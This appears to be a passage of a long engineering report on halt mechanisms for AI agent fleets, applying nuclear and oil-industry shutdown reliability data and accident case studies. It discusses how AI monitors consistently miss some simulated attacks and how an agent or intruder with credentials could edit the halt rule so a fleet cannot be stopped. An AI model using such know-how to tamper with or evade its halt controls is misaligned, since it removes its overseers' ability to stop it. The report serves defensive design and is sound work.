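Let three monitors watch the purchasing fleet, each with six false alarms a year, and let staff take eight hours to clear an alarm. If any one monitor can halt the fleet, the spurious trip rate (STR) is simply the sum of the three alarm rates:

STR = 3λ = 3 × 6 = 18 a year

Here λ is the rate of false alarms, not of hidden failures. If two monitors must agree, a false alarm halts the fleet only when one of the other two also raises a false alarm within the eight hours. The first alarm can come from any of the three monitors, at a rate of 3λ, and the chance that one of the others joins it is about 2λT, where T is eight hours as a fraction of a year:

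STR ≈ 3λ × 2λT = 6 × 6² × 8/8,760 ≈ 0.2 a year

That is one needless halt in five years. However, a planned bulk purchase or a faulty data feed may set off all three monitors together. If such shared events cause a tenth of each monitor's false alarms, then β = 0.1 and the rate rises to:

STR ≈ 6((1 − β)λ)²T + βλ ≈ 0.16 + 0.6 ≈ 0.8 a year

Requiring monitors to agree before a halt also makes the system more likely to miss an emergency. In the last column of the table, each monitor is assumed to miss one real emergency in ten, independently of the others.

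| Monitors needed to halt | Needless halts a year, independent false alarms | Needless halts a year, a tenth shared | Emergencies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The only monitor | 6 | 6 | 10% |
| Any one of three | 18 | 17 | 0.1% |
| Two of three | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.8% |
| Two of four | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4% |
| All three | under 0.001 | 0.6 | 27% |

Requiring two of three monitors to agree before a halt results in fewer missed emergencies and fewer needless halts than using a single monitor. Adding a fourth monitor while still requiring two cuts missed emergencies to about a seventh but slightly increases needless halts. Requiring all of three monitors to agree is a poor choice because it misses more than a quarter of emergencies and does little to reduce shared false alarms.

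Lundteigen and Rausand give a general rule for the trade-off. If k of n detectors must agree, the layer can tolerate n − k detectors that fail to respond and k − 1 that raise false alarms. Final elements have the same trade-off. If a pipeline has two shutdown valves, either can stop the flow in an emergency, but either can also close by mistake. The purchasing company's second halt path likewise adds a second way to stop the fleet by accident.

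The company needs separate beta factors for false alarms and missed emergencies. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but cannot make it close early. A bulk purchase could similarly trigger every monitor without making any of them less likely to detect a real fault.

Monitors can miss the same attacks far more often than the table assumes. Axios reports a test in which Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. Halting when any one of the ten runs flagged an attack would therefore have stopped 20 attacks, and halting only when all ten did would have stopped eight. Running the same monitor more often could not have caught the 20 that it missed every time.

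If the second monitor checks orders only once an hour, requiring its agreement can also delay detection by up to an hour, which may be longer than the purchasing company can wait.

### The trigger threshold

Whether to halt on a given alarm depends on the probability p that the danger is real. Let C be the cost of a needless halt and L the loss that a halt would prevent in a real emergency, after subtracting the cost of the halt itself. Halting is a mistake with probability 1 − p and then costs C. Carrying on is a mistake with probability p and then costs L. Halting has the lower expected cost when:

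(1 − p)C < pL, or p > C / (C + L)

If L is $5 million, the company should accept a $50,000 halt once the probability of real danger exceeds 1%. For a $2 million halt, the threshold is 29%.

The alarm rates show whether an alarm reaches these thresholds. If real emergencies occur once in ten years, the three monitors produce about 180 false alarms for each real one. The next table shows how the probability of a real emergency changes as the monitors report, and the highest cost at which a halt is still worthwhile.

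| What the monitors have reported | Probability of real danger | Highest justified cost of a halt |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, the others still checking | 0.6% | $28,000 |
| One alarm, the others find nothing | 0.015% | $750 |
| Two alarms, a tenth of false alarms shared | 11% | $640,000 |
| Two alarms, false alarms independent | 33% | $2.5 million |

A first alarm therefore justifies a cheap pause while the other monitors check. If they find nothing, the agents should resume. Two alarms justify a $2 million halt if the monitors' false alarms are independent, but not if the monitors share a tenth of their false alarms.

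The loss L is usually the least certain number. If the halt could prevent $50 million of damage instead of $5 million, the threshold for a $2 million halt falls from 29% to 4%. A company will also set its threshold too high if it counts only its own losses, because runaway agents can harm suppliers or strangers.

### Making a halt cheaper

Much of the cost of a halt comes from restarting. In Ansari and colleagues' example, restarting the equipment takes two and a half hours of a roughly three-hour outage. The facility has four shutdown levels. The lowest stops one piece of equipment, the next stops one of two parallel production lines, and the third stops the whole plant but keeps it under pressure. The highest also releases the pressure, which extends the outage to five hours.

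A fleet can have similar stages. In the first stage, the payment provider could hold new orders in a queue instead of rejecting them. If the alarm proves false, the company releases the queue, and the only harm is a short delay. In the second stage, the company could revoke the keys, which is harder to reverse because every agent must log in again and staff must check its unfinished orders.

Stages can also depend on how far a reading is from normal. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a steam plant where a less severe fault triggers a trip only after a delay, which gives the ordinary controls time to recover. The purchasing monitors could wait ten minutes before acting on a small rise in orders and act immediately on a tenfold rise. The delay has to end before suppliers ship.

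Halting a subgroup reduces C but can also reduce L. If halting all 10,000 agents costs $2 million, halting 500 might cost $100,000. If a faulty update has reached only those 500, stopping them still prevents the full $5 million loss, so the threshold drops from 29% to 2%. But if every agent has the fault, stopping 500 prevents only a twentieth of the loss, and the threshold stays at 29%.

A company can halt a subgroup of agents only if it has divided the fleet beforehand. In Ansari and colleagues' plant, a false reading on a vessel that both production lines share stops both lines. Similarly, if all 10,000 agents shared one purchasing key, disabling it would affect all of them, much as Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 reached every user.

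### Credentials that expire unless renewed

In a *fail-closed* design, the system stops when its protection breaks. A common example is a valve that needs power to stay open, with a spring that closes it when the power fails. According to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, such a system may be prone to spurious activation.

The purchasing company could give its agents keys that expire after 15 minutes, with a separate service that renews them only while no halt is in force. The service halts the fleet by no longer renewing the keys. If the service crashes or loses its access rights, the agents also stop within 15 minutes, so a fault that might have stayed hidden causes a spurious trip that alerts the company. Axios describes a similar proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, under which AI chips would run only with a valid license.

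Whether expiring keys are worthwhile again depends on C. The original halt path develops 0.1 hidden failures a year and has a PFD of 0.05 with yearly tests. If expiring keys expose 90% of those failures, the PFD falls to 0.005. With one emergency in ten years and L at $5 million, that saves about $22,500 a year. But the keys also cause 0.09 more needless halts a year, which cost $4,500 if each halt costs $50,000 and $180,000 if each costs $2 million. At $2 million a halt, monthly tests are better because they achieve a similar PFD without the extra halts, provided the tests themselves do not stop the fleet.

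The renewal service can also cause halts. It must renew about 11 keys a second for 10,000 agents, and any outage longer than 15 minutes stops them all. Keys that last an hour would survive a longer outage but could keep working for up to an hour after the company ordered a halt. Testing is still necessary, because a faulty service might keep renewing keys during a halt.

Fail-closed design is unsuitable where stopping is dangerous. Reactors bypass some of the trips that protect their emergency equipment from damage, because a needless trip could stop that equipment during an accident. NRC's *Issue 110* considers keeping those trips active and notes that spurious trips might complicate the operators' recovery. Agents that defend a network against intruders may need a similar exception.

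### What businesses lose when their agents stop

Businesses already stop agents fairly often. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports on a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by the communications company Sinch. In the survey, 74% of enterprises had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after deployment, most often because the agent exposed customer data. The share was 81% among companies with the most developed oversight, perhaps because they notice more problems.

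The services that agents depend on also fail without anyone ordering a halt. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* lists 51 days of significant disruption at four AI services in early 2026, 39 of them at Anthropic's Claude. Fang reports in *The AI Paradox and the Hidden Costs of Downtime* that every technology leader surveyed by Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, had experienced an AI-related outage in the past year.

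The cost of stopping agents is much less clear. Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime 2026* (2026) puts the average loss from unplanned outages at $300 million a year for each of the world's 2,000 largest companies. That figure covers all their computer systems, so it cannot serve as C for a fleet of purchasing agents. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) urges organizations to plan for a shutdown that could disrupt their daily work.

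The purchasing company can measure C, the cost of an unnecessary halt, during its yearly exercise of halting the whole fleet. It would record how many orders arrive late, how many need correcting by hand and how long the restart takes. An exercise at a quiet time would underestimate C, because a false alarm can also come at the busiest hour of the month.

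## Test records of industrial shutdown equipment

The purchasing company assumed values for the rate of hidden failures and the beta factor in its calculations. For offshore platforms and nuclear reactors, engineers can estimate both from decades of records.

### Offshore valves and detectors

Norwegian oil and gas operators have reported their safety tests to the national regulator since 2002. The latest results, in Havtil's *Hovedrapport 2025 Utviklingstrekk norsk sokkel* (2026), cover 65 to 85 installations, depending on the equipment. Riser valves close the pipes between a platform and the seabed, blowdown valves open to release pressure, and downhole valves close a well below the seabed.

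| Equipment | Tests in 2025 | Failures in 2025 | Share failed in 2025 | Share failed, 2016–2025 | Industry norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riser emergency shutdown valves | 1,316 | 10 | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1% |
| Blowdown valves | 3,279 | 36 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1% |
| Downhole safety valves | 7,316 | 205 | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2% |
| Gas detectors | 17,386 | 51 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Fire detectors | 33,004 | 42 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% |

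Of the ten riser valve failures in 2025, seven were in closing tests and three in leak tests. Havtil sets the exact failure definitions in its reporting requirements, but operators still differ on some of them, such as the pressure at which a relief valve should open.

Because the probability of failure on demand (PFD) peaks just before a test, its average is about half the share of tests that fail. For a single riser valve over the ten years, that average is about 0.7%, if the tests find every fault. Testing twice as often roughly halves the share of failed tests, even if the valves break just as often.

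Whether the industry meets its own norm for downhole valves can depend on how the failure rate is calculated. When Havtil pools all tests, the 2025 failure rate is 2.8%, above the 2% norm. When it averages the failure rates of individual installations, the result is 1.9%, below the norm. The results differ because pooling gives more weight to installations that run more tests, while averaging weights every installation equally.

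Averages also hide poor results at individual installations. Most installations had no riser valve failures in 2025, but 43 of the 65 that tested blowdown valves have a long-run average failure rate above the norm, even though the industry relaxed that norm from 0.5% to 1% in 2016. An operator can learn little from a single installation's record. The average installation ran 19 riser valve tests in 2025, so one failure would give it a 5% failure rate. It would need about 300 tests without a failure, or 16 years at that pace, to show with 95% confidence that it meets the 1% norm.

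### Reactor protection systems

A reactor protection system shuts down, or scrams, a reactor by dropping control rods into the core. The NRC commissioned a series of studies of these systems, NUREG/CR-5500, with a volume for each reactor manufacturer. Eide, Beck and colleagues analyzed Westinghouse reactors (1998) and General Electric reactors (1999) in volumes that are both titled *Reliability Study*. The NRC's *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* and its *Reliability Study* of Babcock & Wilcox reactors cover the other two manufacturers.

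The researchers reviewed about 25,000 records. They counted component failures that could prevent a scram (an emergency reactor shutdown) and left out those that only caused spurious trips. In the Westinghouse study, the whole system fails if ten or more of about 50 control rods do not drop fully.

| Manufacturer | Period | Records reviewed | Estimated failures per million demands | Share from common causes |
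|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westinghouse | 1984–1995 | 15,000 | 20 to 22 | 94 to 95% |
| General Electric | 1984–1995 | 7,000 | 5.8 | Nearly 100% |
| Combustion Engineering | 1984–1998 | 2,400 | 6.5 to 7.5 | About 99% |
| Babcock & Wilcox | 1984–1998 | 600 | 0.8 to 1.6 | Over 99% |

The shares are this high because independent failures rarely coincide, as with the purchasing company's two halt paths. For example, a Westinghouse system has two electronic cards that pass on the signal to scram and needs only one of them. A card fails in about one in 2,900 demands. If the cards failed independently, both would fail in about one in 8.7 million demands. Eide and colleagues estimate that a common cause disables both in one in 100,000 demands, which makes a double failure almost 90 times as likely.

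That pair of cards accounts for 46% of the estimated PFD of the main Westinghouse design, but the estimate includes no observed failure of both cards. Both failed once, in 1989, because of maintenance during a shutdown, and staff found the fault before restarting the reactor. The researchers left this event out of their main estimate and relied on what they knew about common-cause failures in other components. The circuit breakers that cut power to the rods contribute less than 10% in the new estimate, although most earlier studies had predicted they would be the largest contributor.

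Actual scrams support a much weaker reliability claim than the model does. Westinghouse systems worked in all 1,845 unplanned scrams in the period. This gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of one in 3,700, using a statistical convention that counts zero failures as half a failure, and the true value could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. The model's figure of one in 45,000 comes from combining component failure rates. The period also begins just after 1983, so it excludes that year's breaker failures at the Salem plant. The researchers note that these could count as system failures, but that the industry then modified the breakers.

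Scramming the reactor by hand lowers the estimated PFD by about 75% in the main Westinghouse design, because the manual signal bypasses the two cards. At General Electric reactors, the reduction is about 55%, because the manual signal still depends on valves that can share a fault. Likewise, a manual button that runs the purchasing company's revocation script cannot help if the script is broken.

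### Beta factors from maintenance records

Beta factors in reliability calculations have often come from expert judgment. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reports a review by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF of about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas facilities, covering three to four years. The researchers counted hidden failures and classed them as common-cause when components of the same type failed for the same reason and staff discovered the failures in the same test or at the same time in operation.

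| Equipment | Hidden failures | Of these, common-cause | Suggested beta factor | Beta factor in 2013 handbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Relief valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process sensors | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

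The suggested beta factors are about two to four times those in the handbook the Norwegian industry was using. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated its values with more field data. If the purchasing company tests its two halt paths monthly, raising the beta factor from 5% to 12% would more than double the PFD, from 0.00023 to 0.00052.

The suggested values are uncertain. One estimate for shutdown valves is 24% (68 of 279 failures), but those 68 came from only 12 events, some of which affected many valves, and the valves did not always protect the same part of the plant. Counting each event as two failures gives 10%, and a third method, which accounts for the size of each group of valves, gives 16%. Hauge and colleagues settled on 12%. Estimates for individual facilities ranged from 5% to 40%, so an average can be far off for any one of them.

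Many of the shared causes would have close counterparts in software. In one event, 19 valves closed too slowly because of badly designed hydraulic connections. In another, 11 valves that open on failure were installed where they should have closed. For shutdown valves, Hauge and colleagues attribute 45% of common causes to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20% to the environment. In the reactor studies, by contrast, 80% of common-cause events came from wear or parts drifting out of specification, but these events mostly weakened components without disabling them.

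Staff often missed the connection between failures. At one facility, six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test, nobody established why, and the same six failed again two years later. Staff elsewhere replaced failed detectors with the same model, or lubricated a stuck valve and passed it once it moved. The purchasing company would make the same mistake if it renewed an expired certificate without checking which other halt paths relied on the same renewal process.

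### Partial strokes and sample halts

Closing a shutdown valve completely can stop production, so many plants test it with a *partial stroke*, in which the valve starts to close and then reopens before the process is interrupted. According to *Reliability modeling subsea SIS partial testing subject to delayed restoration*, this test can detect sticking and delayed operation without disturbing production further.

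A partial stroke cannot show that the valve will close fully or seal once closed. Of the 266 hidden failures that SINTEF found in shutdown valves other than riser valves, 153 were slow closing, 100 failures to operate and 13 leaks. A partial stroke could have caught some of the first two kinds but none of the leaks.

In an example from exida's *Why does my proof test coverage change with partial stroke testing*, even a full stroke finds only 60% of hidden failures. A partial stroke would also find some of these, such as stuck stems, so a plant cannot add the coverage of the two tests. If partial strokes had already found two-thirds of the failures a full stroke can find, the full stroke would detect only about a third of those remaining.

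The equivalent for AI agents is a *sample halt*, which stops a small part of the fleet while the rest keeps working. For example, the purchasing company could halt 100 of its 10,000 agents each week, chosen at random from those working. It would check with the payment provider that they place no more orders, then examine what they left unfinished. This is a better test than revoking the key of one spare agent, because working agents may hold stored keys, have orders in progress or be restarting.

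If a fault makes 1% of agents miss the halt, a sample of 100 agents has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and four weekly samples together have a 98% chance. If the fault affects 10% of agents, the first sample will almost certainly include one. Sample halts are therefore good at catching a fault that spreads gradually, for example through an update that reaches a few more agents each day.

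In 1984, a problem at General Electric reactors affected all the valves that help insert the control rods, because their seats were made of an unsuitable material. Two similar events in 1994 affected fewer valves. Plants must test 10% of the control rods every four months, and Eide and colleagues believe that these tests helped plants discover such problems before they became catastrophic.

But a sample halt, like the test with one spare agent, cannot reveal a fault that appears only when the whole fleet stops. For a similar reason, Westinghouse plants move each control rod a short distance every month and also time a full drop at each refueling or every 18 months. The purchasing company could combine weekly sample halts with its yearly halt of the whole fleet.

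The company should also record how long each halt takes. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, explains that the force a valve needs and the force its actuator can supply both change in service, so a valve can pass a test with little margin left. Similarly, if revocation must finish within 15 minutes and takes 5 minutes in January and 14 in June, the halt passes both tests but may fail the next one.

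### Test conditions and real emergencies

Test records show how often equipment fails under test conditions, which may differ from those in an emergency. SINTEF found a facility where all the riser valves closed at normal operating pressure but not at low pressure, when they were also required to close. A partial-stroke test at normal pressure would probably have missed the fault.

At another facility, several shutdown valves closed too slowly during a real fire. They shared a hydraulic power unit that workers had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. Earlier test results could not have predicted this, because the overhaul changed the system after those tests.

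Real emergencies are too rare to supply the missing data. Over 15 years, actual scrams revealed only two component failures at Combustion Engineering reactors and none at Babcock & Wilcox reactors. Tests and routine inspections revealed nearly all the other failures.

Records are even less useful for software that changes every week. A valve test from 2016 is still some evidence about the same valve in 2026, but a halt test covers only the software version that was tested. A company that updates its agents every week and halts 100 of them after each update without a failure will have 5,200 successful tests after a year. Only 100 of those cover the current version, which is enough to be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of agents will miss a halt. The other 5,100 show how rarely past updates have broken the halt, which helps predict the effect of the next update only if it resembles the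 earlier ones.

### Halt-test records for AI agents

It is unclear whether any operator of AI agents publishes comparable records of halt tests. Axios described a test of Anthropic's monitoring, but it measured only whether monitors detected attacks, not whether a halt would then have worked.

Operators of AI agents could report halt tests in the format of the Norwegian reports. Havtil collects the number of tests and failures for each type of equipment and publishes them with codes in place of operator and installation names. For AI agents, a test could count as a failure if an agent still affected an outside service after a set deadline, according to that service's own records. Operators would also need to report the software version, the share of the fleet they halted and how busy the fleet was.

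They should also report each test separately, because a low yearly failure rate can include a week in which many agents failed to stop. Suppose the purchasing company halts a sample of 100 agents each week for 52 weeks, and 26 of the 5,200 keep running. The yearly failure rate is 0.5%. If 20 of the 26 failures came in a single week, after a faulty update, then a fifth of that week's sample kept running. In a real emergency that week, a halt would have left about 2,000 of the 10,000 agents placing orders.

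## Accidents in which the shutdown failed or did harm

Test records show how often shutdown equipment fails, but they seldom explain why a shutdown that worked in tests fails in a real emergency. Accident investigators can often explain this because they take the equipment apart and reconstruct what happened second by second. They cannot calculate a failure rate, however, because they study only cases where something visibly went wrong. A company with a fleet of agents can best use their reports as a list of failure mechanisms to look for in its own halt.

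### A shared drain at Browns Ferry

On June 28, 1980, operators were shutting down Browns Ferry 3, a reactor in Alabama, for maintenance. At about a third of full power they scrammed it by hand, a routine step that normally drives the control rods almost fully into the core within three seconds. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 80-17* (1980), 76 of the 185 rods stopped short, all on the east side. The operators needed three more scrams and about 15 minutes to finish inserting them.

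Each rod had its own drive, with separate valves and a separate supply of pressurized water. During a scram, this water pushes a piston, and the water on the other side of the piston has to drain away. Lanik (1981), in *Summary of the AEOD Analysis and Evaluation of Browns Ferry Unit 3*, explains that all the drives on the east side drained into the same set of pipes, which should have been empty. Lanik estimates that only about 40 of the pipes' roughly 300 gallons of space remained, so the water from the east drives soon had nowhere to go.

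| Scram | Draining time beforehand | Rods not fully inserted |
|---|---|---|
| First | None | 76 |
| Second | 93 seconds | 59 |
| Third | 53 seconds | 47 |
| Fourth | Longer | 0 |

Repeating the scram helped only to the extent that the operators had drained the pipes between attempts. Water leaking past the drives' seals could refill the pipes within two minutes.

The designers had foreseen that water might collect and installed four float switches to scram the reactor before the pipes filled. But the switches were in a tank on the west side, at the far end of about 150 feet of narrow, nearly level pipe. The tank could empty faster than the east pipes fed it, so it could stay almost dry while those pipes filled. Lanik concludes that the switches could not have given reliable warning even if every drain had been clear. Earlier scrams might not have revealed the problem either, because in the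 manufacturer's tests a rod still inserted fully with 40% of the space taken up.

Investigators never established why the water had collected. An obstruction in a drain or vent seemed most likely, but the first scram may have flushed it out, or staff may have removed it by accident during the inspection.

A fleet can also have the equivalent of a shared drain. Suppose each purchasing agent must hand its open orders to a queue before it stops, and half the fleet uses the same queue. If that queue is nearly full, thousands of agents will get stuck partway through the halt, and resending the command will not help until someone clears the queue. A monitor on the program that reads from the queue could miss the blockage, as the float switches did, because a blocked queue delivers little work and the program looks idle. The company should measure the free space in the queue and, as in any controlled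 stop, revoke the keys after a fixed delay.

Five days after the event, the NRC told operators of similar reactors to check for water within three days and to carry out two test scrams within 20 days. It also required training, since the emergency instructions at Browns Ferry had not covered a failed scram. Lanik's office then found a potentially worse fault. A drop in the air pressure that holds the scram valves shut could let water leak through them and fill the pipes on both sides within minutes, without moving the rods enough to alert anyone. In January 1981, the NRC ordered these reactors to scram automatically when the air pressure falls. New design criteria also required the sensors to detect water before it could disable the scram, even if nothing was draining.

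### An unnoticed failure at Salem

On February 25, 1983, the water level in a steam generator at the Salem 1 reactor in New Jersey fell too low, and the protection system signaled for an emergency shutdown. Two circuit breakers supply power to the control rods, and opening either one is enough to drop the rods. Neither opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later.

While looking into the failure, staff discovered that on February 22, three days earlier, the breakers had also failed to respond to an automatic signal and the operators had also scrammed the reactor by hand. According to the NRC, the investigation of that earlier event concentrated on why a manual scram had been necessary and missed the failure of both breakers. *Fission Stories #106*, from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, recounts that the evidence was in the control room indications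 and computer data, but staff restarted the reactor without noticing it. The NRC fined the owners $850,000, its largest fine until then.

On both days, both breakers failed because a latch had jammed in the part that receives the automatic signal. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the jamming to wear from improper maintenance.

A manual halt can also hide the failure of an automatic one in a fleet. Suppose the purchasing monitors signal a halt at 10:00, and the manager on duty, who has seen the same duplicate orders, revokes the keys by hand at 10:01. The agents stop, and everyone starts investigating what caused the duplicates. If the automatic script had failed, nobody would know. Every real emergency tests all the halt paths that receive a signal, but someone has to check the results. The company could require staff to find out which path stopped the agents before they restart the fleet.

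An NRC task force proposed adding a second, different scram system to reactors of Salem's type. At an NRC meeting, W. Kerr asked how this would address the problem, since the task force had blamed poor maintenance and poor management. A different design would not have the latch that jammed, but the same staff might neglect both systems. The objection applies equally to a second halt path for agents if the same overworked team maintains it.

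### The US rule on failures to scram

The nuclear industry and its regulator had already argued about failed scrams for more than a decade. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* describes how the NRC's staff settled in 1978 on a safety objective of one in a million per reactor-year. Some participants thought existing designs failed as often as one in 1,000, while others thought the rate was already well below the objective. Experience could not settle the disagreement, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million per reactor-year would take about three million reactor-years without a failure.

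Reactor manufacturers and utilities opposed the staff's proposals until the failures at Browns Ferry and Salem weakened their case, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *When Never Isn't Quite Long Enough*. In July 1983, the NRC sent every US reactor operator *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), a list that covered the reliability of the scram system and general management. The same month, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 Related to Anticipated Transients Without Scram* (Minogue, 1983) recommended requiring design changes that would either improve the shutdown systems or limit the damage if a reactor did not shut down. The NRC published its final rule, 10 CFR 50.62, in 1984.

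The second kind of change matters for agents because it is designed for cases where the halt has failed. For the purchasing company, a daily spending limit at the bank would cap the loss even if every agent kept running.

The accidents did not settle the dispute over rates. Lochbaum points out in *Fission Stories #107* that a major risk study in the early 1970s had put the odds of blocked drainage pipes interfering with a scram at less than one in 10 million. At that rate, if US reactors had scrammed 10,000 times by 1980, the chance of even one such event would have been less than one in 1,000. The Browns Ferry failure is strong evidence that the estimate was too low, if a blockage caused it. But a single event is compatible with a wide range of higher rates, so it cannot establish the actual rate.

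Accident counts also omit failures that nobody notices. If Salem's breakers had opened on February 25, the failure on February 22 might have gone unnoticed. A company whose halt fails once should therefore distrust a very low calculated PFD, but it cannot work out the true figure from one failure.

### A test lever at Buncefield

The Buncefield oil depot, north of London, had the two separate protections a fuel tank should have. A gauge showed staff the level in the tank, and an independent high-level switch was meant to close the incoming pipelines automatically if the level rose too far. On December 11, 2005, both failed on a tank that was filling with gasoline.

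*Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, the British regulators of major industrial hazards, describes how the accident unfolded. The tank's gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., so the level it displayed never rose high enough to trigger the alarms. The tank began to overflow at about 5:37. At 6:01, after people had noticed a cloud of vapor, someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started the firefighting water pump. A spark from the pump probably ignited the vapor. The explosion and fire injured more than 40 people and engulfed over 20 tanks.

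The gauge had stuck 14 times in just over three months, and staff had repeatedly freed it without finding the cause. The independent switch failed for a different reason. It had a lever for testing, with three positions:

- In the horizontal position, the switch worked normally.
- Raising the lever simulated a full tank, so staff could check that the alarm circuit responded.
- Lowering the lever tested switches that detect a low level. On a high-level switch like this one, it disabled the protection.

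The switch needed a padlock to hold its lever horizontal between tests. The manufacturer did not explain this to the company that installed the switch, whose staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. Without the padlock, the lever could remain in the lower position or fall into it after a test, so the switch could pass the test and then be out of action.

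The same can happen when a company tests a halt script in a "dry run" mode, which performs every step except the revocation. If an engineer forgets to switch the mode off, the script will report success in the next emergency but revoke nothing. A reminder in the procedure is equivalent to the padlock. After the accident, the manufacturer added a stronger safeguard, a pin that stops the lever from moving below horizontal. The company could similarly make dry-run mode end automatically after ten minutes, or rely instead on sample halts, which revoke real keys.

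Buncefield's control screen also displayed a red emergency "stop" button that was supposed to close all the valves beside the tanks, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and the maintenance company had never tested the button. The remaining ways to stop the flow in two of the three pipelines, including the one filling the tank, were the high-level switch, a telephone call to another terminal, and an alarm point on a neighboring site.

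In 2010, a court fined five companies a total of about £4.35 million. The switch's manufacturer and installer paid £1,000 each. By then, a joint group of regulators, industry and trade unions, described in HSE's *Buncefield response*, had agreed on stricter standards for British sites that store large volumes of gasoline.

### Malware in the safety controllers

The staff at Buncefield disabled their protection by accident, whereas an attacker at the Saudi petrochemical plant tried to take control of the plant's protection. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) dates the attack to August 2017. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye, the security company that investigated the attack and named the malware Triton. The attacker gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and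 deployed Triton from there to reprogram them. Some controllers then went into a failed safe state and shut the plant down, which led the owner to investigate.

The Washington Times (2017) reported that FireEye's Mandiant division had concluded "with moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage and shut the plant down inadvertently. The plant therefore discovered the attack partly because the attacker made a mistake and partly because the controllers stopped the process when something went wrong inside them. A more careful attacker might have left the plant running with a shutdown layer that no longer protected it.

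Patching the controllers would not have been enough, because the malware got in through the access that engineers need to do their work. An executive at Schneider Electric, the controllers' manufacturer, told Automation World for its article *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* that the malware exploited no inherent vulnerability in the product. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to check that laptops from other networks were clean before connecting them to the safety network. It also recommended triggering an alarm whenever the controllers' key switch is in "program mode", and removing and securing the key.

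In the purchasing fleet, the equivalent weakness is permission to edit the halt rule. An intruder, or an agent with the right credentials, could raise the limit from 20 duplicate orders to 20 million. Every monitor would still run, and the fleet would look normal. The company should keep that permission on accounts that no agent can reach, require a second person to approve changes, and raise an alarm whenever the rule is open for editing. It should also treat an unexplained halt as possible tampering, because staff who dismissed it as another false alarm and restarted the agents would give the intruder another chance.

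### The emergency button at Chernobyl

In the accidents described so far, the shutdown did too little or nothing, but at Chernobyl, on April 26, 1986, it probably made the emergency worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) revised its account of the causes in 1992, in a report known as INSAG-7, after Soviet experts disclosed more about the reactor's design.

Control rods absorb neutrons, which slows the chain reaction. As IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) explains, most rods in this type of reactor also had a graphite section below the absorbing section. When operators withdrew such a rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 meters of water beneath it. In an emergency shutdown, the graphite moved down and displaced that water. Because water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, the reaction sped up at the bottom of the core before the absorbing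 section arrived. A fully withdrawn rod took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

This mattered little as long as enough rods were already partly inserted. On the night of the accident, the operators were running a test at 200 megawatts of heat instead of the planned 700, and they had withdrawn almost all the rods to keep the reactor going. According to Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the emergency button at 1:23:40, and alarms for a rapid rise in power followed three seconds later. The log for 1:24 records severe shocks and rods that had stopped before reaching the bottom.

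The IAEA's experts think inserting the rods was the most likely final step, but they write that the truth may never be known. The pumps were also slowing down, which let more of the cooling water boil, and in this reactor extra steam increased the power. The experts argue that it hardly matters which effect came last, because the flaw in the rods existed and could have caused the accident.

Engineers had discovered the flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. Apparently, many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

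The operators had little chance of recognizing those conditions. A rule required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core, but they thought its purpose was to keep the power evenly distributed. The computer that calculated the figure was 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce each result. The protection system did not use the figure. The same rods served for everyday control and emergency shutdown, so the operators' routine adjustments used up the reactor's capacity for emergency shutdown.

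A halt can also backfire when a fleet is already malfunctioning. Suppose the purchasing agents respond to a revoked key by trying to log in again. Normally, the login service can handle the extra requests. But if a fault has already made the agents open thousands of sessions, revocation will send more requests to a service near its limit, and it may crash before it has processed all the revocations. An exercise under normal load would not reveal this problem.

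The company would first need to know how much load the login service can bear during a halt. It could then show staff the remaining margin and trigger the halt automatically while enough remains. It could also have the payment provider block orders, a step that does not depend on the login service.

Soviet engineers later made comparable changes. According to the IAEA, they replaced the rods with a design that leaves no water beneath the graphite, and cut the insertion time from 18 to 12 seconds. They added a separate system of 24 fast rods that acts in under 2.5 seconds. The control room now displays absorption in the core as an equivalent number of rods, and operators need two keys to bypass the emergency protection.

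### An unsafe holding state at Torrance

A shutdown can work as designed and still leave a plant in danger. In February 2015, a turbine was vibrating in the unit that breaks heavy oil into gasoline at an ExxonMobil refinery in Torrance, California. On February 16, the vibration reached its limit and the control system automatically put the unit into a standby state called "Safe Park". The unit exploded 44 hours later while still in that state.

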